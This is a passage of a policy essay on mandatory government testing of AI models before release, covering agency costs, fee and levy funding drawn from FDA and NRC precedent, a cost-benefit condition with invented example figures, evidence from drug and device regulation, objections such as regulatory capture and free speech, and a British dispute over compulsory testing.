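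A sandbox for a dozen firms needs far fewer people. If it employed two lawyers, two engineers, a data protection specialist and a coordinator at €100,000 each, staff would cost €600,000 a year, or €50,000 a firm. The start-up with the CV tool would also need a few weeks of outside testing, which might add €30,000. Spain's estimated budget was much higher, at about €360,000 for each of its 12 participants, but it covered about three years, and the pilot also produced guides for other firms.

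By either estimate, a sandbox costs a small fraction of what frontier testing does in a year, but it may still be an expensive way to explain the law. Ahern describes sandboxes as highly resource-intensive and, drawing on the World Bank, notes that innovation hubs and similar services can help far more small firms, and sooner. Small countries have particular reason to consider these alternatives. Ahern counts financial sandboxes in about 70 percent of EU states as of 2024 and suggests that limited expertise, staff and money may partly explain why the others had none.

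### Who should pay

Taxpayers fund CAISI and the British institute. This keeps developers from gaining influence through the budget, and it makes sense because everyone benefits if an agency prevents a catastrophe. The disadvantage is that the agency's budget depends on yearly politics and may not rise when companies release more models and its workload grows.

A fee for each review would make the two rise together. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and industry fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. In return, the FDA aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority ones within six. If the FDA misses the target, the company still can't sell its drug without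 approval, whereas OpenAI's plan would let a company go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The fees paid for more reviewers, but Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the amount of money for staff mattered more than its source. Congress could presumably have achieved the same speed with tax money if it had been willing to spend it.

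In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it points to a problem with deadlines rather than fees, and Congress could also impose deadlines on a tax-funded agency. The fees do create a subtler dependence, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal. For the first ten years, the law also barred the agency from spending fee money on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI law should from the start allow the agency to spend fees on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

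The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. It charges reactor operators an annual fee of roughly $5 million per reactor and bills for individual reviews by the hour, at a standard rate of $318 in fiscal 2025. At that rate, four weeks' work by a team of eight would cost an AI developer about $407,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

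Hourly billing gives a regulator little financial reason to finish quickly, and applicants have long complained about slow and expensive reviews. Congress responded in 2024 with a law that cut the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants to $148. An executive order in May 2025 called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and for caps on hourly fees. Annual fees create a different problem, because when a reactor closes, the others have to cover more of the commission's fixed costs. Congress therefore capped what each operator pays in annual fees in 2019.

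An AI agency would have an extreme form of this problem because it might have only five developers paying fees. If it needed $100 million a year and charged only for reviews, it would have to charge about $3.3 million for each of 30 reviews. If developers submitted 20 models the next year, the agency would lose a third of its income but still have to pay its teams. Charging per review would also give the agency a financial reason to classify minor updates as new models, and give developers a financial reason to present significant changes as minor updates.

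A yearly levy on all covered developers avoids these incentives. If a $100 million levy were divided in proportion to AI revenue, a developer with half the group's sales would pay $50 million and one with 2 percent would pay $2 million. This partly answers the complaint that testing makes new competitors pay to enter the market. The levy can also finance the pooled fund for independent verifiers. But a developer that paid half the budget could still pressure the agency by threatening to move its business abroad or lobbying for a lower rate.

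The safest arrangement is to combine tax funding with a levy. Taxes should pay for the five permanent teams and their secure computers, so that the agency can do its basic work even if a large developer refuses to pay. The levy can cover inference, outside verifiers and extra staff for busy periods, at a rate that Congress sets by formula rather than leaving to negotiation. The agency should collect the levy in advance and keep several months of it in reserve, because testing four Gemini models in one autumn can otherwise use up the year's money early.

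## Whether the benefits justify the costs

Even $100 million a year for a testing agency is small compared with what developers spend. Most of the burden of mandatory testing falls on companies that lose sales while they wait and on users who get a useful product later or never. To justify that burden, a legislature needs a better reason than that AI can be dangerous, because many dangerous products are sold without a government test.

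### Four premises

The usual case for a compulsory test rests on four claims:

- Some of the harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the product.
- Buyers cannot judge the risk.
- Some of the harm cannot be undone.
- A test can find enough of the danger in time.

Harm to outsiders is easy to show for frontier models, since people who catch a virus engineered with a model's help never agreed to its terms of use. The CV tool also harms outsiders, because the employer buys it and the applicants suffer from its mistakes, but the harm is much smaller and discrimination law already covers some of it.

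The claim about buyers comes from medicine. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 essay on drug regulation, describes a market in which patients leave the choice to doctors, who do not suffer the consequences of a bad drug and rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. An employer choosing hiring software and a parent whose child talks to a chatbot are in a similar position. According to the United Nations, its Secretary-General has called for child-specific safety testing, with independent oversight, before any company deploys a system that children can reach. The claim about buyers matters less for frontier models than it seems to. A company that knew a coding assistant could also help a terrorist might still buy it, because the company is not the likely victim.

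*Certified Safe* (2024) recounts an American disaster of 1937 that illustrates the other two premises. A drug company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, having checked only its flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recovered the remaining 234 gallons. A toxicity test would have caught the fault, and Congress began requiring evidence of safety the following year. The FDA could at least collect the bottles, but nobody can collect the copies of a published model, and withdrawing a hosted one does not cure people already infected. By contrast, a rejected job applicant can receive compensation, although she may never learn why the tool ranked her low.

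The premise that testing will find the danger in time is the weakest one for frontier models, because tests have limits, and the strongest one for the CV tool, because that tool does only one narrow job.

The argument also assumes that developers would not find the danger and act on it themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing had shown that the model did not meet safety standards (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Cancels Release of Newest Model Due to Safety Concerns* (2026)). A government test of that model would probably have prevented nothing. A mandate helps when a developer would have released a model despite known dangers, or when its own staff missed a fault.

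### A condition and two examples

Testing is worth its cost if

*p × s × L > T + D + W*

where *p* is the chance that a release causes serious harm without the test, *s* is the share of that harm the test would prevent and *L* is the loss. On the other side, *T* is the cost of testing, *D* the cost of delay and *W* the expected cost of wrongly holding back harmless products. The numbers below are invented.

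| | Frontier model | CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm (*p*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Share prevented (*s*) | 25% | 50% |
| Loss (*L*) | $100 billion | €300,000 |
| Expected benefit | $250 million | €30,000 |
| Testing (*T*) | $3.3 million | €30,000 |
| Delay (*D*) | $82 million | €60,000 |
| Wrongly held releases (*W*) | $0.8 million | €4,000 |
| Total cost | $86 million | €94,000 |

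The frontier model is worth $1 billion a year more to its developer and users than the model it replaces, and its release is delayed by 30 days. The agency also holds 2 percent of harmless models for another 15 days. The CV tool is worth €20,000 a month and waits three months for an outside tester. The tester wrongly holds one tool in ten for another two months. If the tool is unfair, it ranks 20,000 applicants before anyone notices. They lose an average of €15 each, though most lose nothing and a few lose a job.

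On these figures, the benefits of the frontier test exceed its costs and those of the outside test of the CV tool do not, but either result could easily change. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the frontier test's benefit is only $25 million, which is less than it costs. The test breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 290, and nobody knows whether a given model's risk is above or below that. If the loss from a catastrophe were $1 trillion, the test would break even at about 1 in 2,900.

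Almost all of the cost comes from delay, which a legislature can reduce even though it has no established figure for the chance of a catastrophe. If testing takes place while the developer prepares for launch, the total cost falls to about $4 million, and the test breaks even at a 1 in 6,000 chance of catastrophe. People who disagree strongly about the danger could all accept a test on those terms.

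Whether testing the CV tool is worthwhile depends on the number of applicants, which the start-up can count. The outside test breaks even at about 63,000 applicants. Below that, the start-up's own testing can still be worthwhile. If it costs €10,000, causes no delay and prevents 40 percent of the harm, the benefit is €24,000. This supports the EU's choice of self-assessment for most high-risk uses, and suggests adding outside tests for the few products used to assess hundreds of thousands of people.

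The condition has two limits. It adds up money regardless of who loses it, yet a tool that illegally disadvantages women is still unacceptable when fixing it costs more than the women lost. It also stops being useful when the possible loss is human extinction, because then almost any probability justifies almost any cost. A legislator who takes that risk seriously still has to ask whether testing reduces it more than other uses of the same money and time would.

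### What drug approval has cost and prevented

Drug approval is the best-studied case of mandatory testing before sale. In 1962 Congress began requiring new drugs to be effective as well as safe, and removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical compounds reaching the American market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. A statistical model fitted to the earlier years predicted about 41 a year for the later period. The number of new drugs in the United States also fell by about half relative to Britain.

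The fall in new drugs would have benefited consumers if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman tested this in several ways, including by checking whether hospitals, which should be expert buyers, had avoided the pre-1962 drugs that ordinary buyers took up. He found little sign that the law had screened out bad drugs in particular, and estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. However, one of his comparisons gives the law some support. On a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

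The 1973 paper studied the rule on effectiveness and did not examine safety. Nobody proposes that a government check whether a frontier model is useful before release, so the 5 to 10 percent figure does not apply to AI. Peltzman tried to weigh safety elsewhere by comparing an occasional drug disaster with delays to major cures, but Seidman calls that analysis "necessarily highly speculative". More generally, the people harmed when a rule prevents a product cannot be identified, so officials will tend to undercount them.

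Later research suggests that the design of the review matters a great deal. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites a 2008 study by Philipson and colleagues, which found that the FDA reforms of 1992 brought large gains to consumers with little loss of safety. Carpenter's finding about drugs approved just before a deadline is evidence against this. Deadlines also have to be enforced. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on generic drugs but set no penalty for taking longer, and in 2015 the median approval took 42 months. Mulligan adds that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to untested ones outside the FDA's control. A company waiting for a frontier model might similarly use an open-weight model that no government has examined.

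Newer evidence comes from medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied established device types that the FDA moved into a lower risk class. When moderate-risk devices no longer needed the strictest review, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent compared with similar devices, and serious accidents did not rise significantly. When low-risk devices were almost entirely exempted from prior review, serious accidents fell. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits, since manufacturers could no longer defend themselves by citing FDA clearance. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which responds to an earlier version, describes the accident results for moderate-risk devices as mixed and somewhat noisy.

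These were mature products whose faults engineers mostly understood. Rogers finds that easing review early, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can raise the risk. Frontier models are at that early stage. Ordinary hiring software is closer to the mature devices, which is another reason to treat it differently from frontier models.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell conclude that approval regulation copied directly from drugs would suit frontier AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance for a stated disease, whereas a model changes with every update and every tool a customer connects to it. Drug reviewers can estimate side effects from trials, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model causes a catastrophe. The risks can also spread beyond a model's users, and several companies may share responsibility for one product. Carpenter and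 Ezell expect approval regulation to become more practical with better evaluations and experience with other AI rules.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It points out that there are few frontier models and that developers build them in similar stages, so a regulator could authorise training, agree on the tests during training and check the results before release. But the obstacles it lists include writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each one, which is much the same problem that Carpenter and Ezell describe. A regulator needs less scientific evidence to hold back a model after a serious finding than to certify that a model is safe.

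### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November 2026 plan for frontier legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He was charging that leading companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. The history of drug regulation gives this charge some support. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms after 1962. In Rogers's data, small, inexperienced firms gained most when the FDA eased its review. A regulator can favour large firms even if nobody lobbies it, because a company that submits six models a year learns what the testers want.

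The cost of a test is still a small barrier to companies building frontier models. *Certified Safe* estimates that training a leading model cost over $100 million in 2024, so a $3.3 million review would add about 3 percent, and a levy based on revenue would charge a newcomer less. The barrier becomes serious if the rule also covers models that are cheap to train or companies that adapt someone else's model. Amodei's motives don't settle the matter. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep the threshold high and to publish how long each company waits.

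Officials could misuse a statutory power to block releases for political ends, which is a more serious danger than capture. An official who can block a model for its hacking ability can also threaten to block it for its political answers, and China already uses its tests for censorship. Supporters reply that the American government suspended Fable 5 without any such statute, so a law that listed the grounds for blocking a release and let a judge review the decision would restrain officials more than they are restrained now. Such a law would restrain formal orders, but it would do less about private pressure, because a company that depends on federal contracts may give way without going to court. Publishing every request to delay or change a release would help limit that pressure.

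In the United States, a developer could also object that a compulsory test before publication restricts free speech. Courts have treated source code as speech, but the claim is weaker for a model's weights, which people can't read as programmers read code, and weaker still for access to a hosted service. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A short hold on publication that lapses unless a judge extends it comes close to that standard. A test of whether a model's opinions are acceptable would rightly have much more trouble in court.

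Opponents also fear that testing would help China catch up. The effect depends on what the rule delays. If every American model reaches the public 30 days late, the public lead shrinks by 30 days in total, because each later model is late by the same amount. China's own clearance process can take months too, but its developers can publish weights that Americans can download without waiting for approval. Delays accumulate if developers must wait before using a model to build its successor. If the wait adds two months to a six-month cycle, a developer completes three models in two years instead of four. A rule on internal use therefore needs an international agreement much more than a release test does.

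Finally, passing a test may make people trust a product too much. Testing might not have stopped thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and is the usual example in arguments for strict drug testing. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the American market. The review's delay protected Americans, because the drug was still under review when evidence of its effects arrived from other countries.

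The protection was incomplete. Seidman reports that the manufacturer had already distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 American doctors, and that ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took some of these tablets. An AI law that covers public release but exempts internal use and trusted partners would leave a similar gap.

### The British dispute

In December 2026 two senior figures in Britain disagreed publicly about testing. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is in aviation and medicine, including for open-weight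 models. She contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the £80 million for the AI Security Institute.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, answered on the BBC the next day. He warned that it would be counterproductive if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, because the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. Faisal presents this as a reply to calls for a law to slow AI down, while Business Quarter presents it as a rejection of compulsory testing. These are different policies, and the objection is much stronger against a law to slow AI down than against compulsory testing.

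In September, the institute temporarily lost early access at the White House's request, although Britain had passed no law. Under a British mandate, an American company could face a demand for access from Britain and a request from its own government to refuse. The company would probably delay its British launch until the Americans had finished. The delay would do British firms some harm, but they could keep using the previous model. Losing frontier models altogether would be far worse, but seems unlikely while developers keep selling in the EU under stricter rules.

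A parliamentary committee had already taken the same position as Metreweli. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and halt deployment. The committee also cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that people will not adopt AI they don't trust.

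Reynolds has the better argument against a British licence that no other country recognises. His case is weaker against a duty to give the institute access to models, if the institute could not delay their release and models were exempt when an allied government had tested them and shared the results. Economists have proposed a similar exemption for generic drugs, which would let Americans buy versions that foreign regulators have approved. The British government prefers to seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027, but it could write the access duty now, to take effect if those talks fail.

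### Other ways to reduce the harm

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, without delaying products. Rogers's results suggest that it can partly replace prior review for mature products. However, the safety gains came mainly from larger manufacturers, because a small firm can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. Most AI developers could do the same after a $100 billion catastrophe. Victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker. Liability therefore suits the CV tool better, as long as applicants can find out how it ranked them.

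Insurance could spread the cost and give someone other than the state a reason to inspect. An insurer that covers 500 hiring tools can learn which faults lead to claims and charge careless firms more, but it has no comparable record of AI catastrophes to set prices from. The American nuclear industry combines private insurance with a shared pool, and the law caps what operators owe beyond that. A similar pool for frontier developers would give them a reason to watch each other, but the cap would leave the largest losses with the public.

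Disclosure costs less and requires less work from regulators. Amodei acknowledges two old objections to regulation, that officials often lack the information to make good decisions and that a technology may be hard to control by the time its effects are clear. He supported disclosure laws in 2025 as a way to learn before writing stricter rules, and now thinks the risks are clear enough to go further. Disclosure works when the reader can act on it, as when an employer refuses to buy a tool with poor results for women. Reading a system card doesn't protect someone who lives near a hacked water plant.

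For most ordinary systems, monitoring after release is a better use of public money than requiring approval before release. Monitoring also helps with hosted frontier models, but not against someone who runs a published model on their own computers.

Defences work against that person too. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in September 2026 that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). A repaired hospital network resists attacks from any model, including foreign ones that no domestic agency has tested. But repairs take time, and a test before release can show which ones the hospital should make first.
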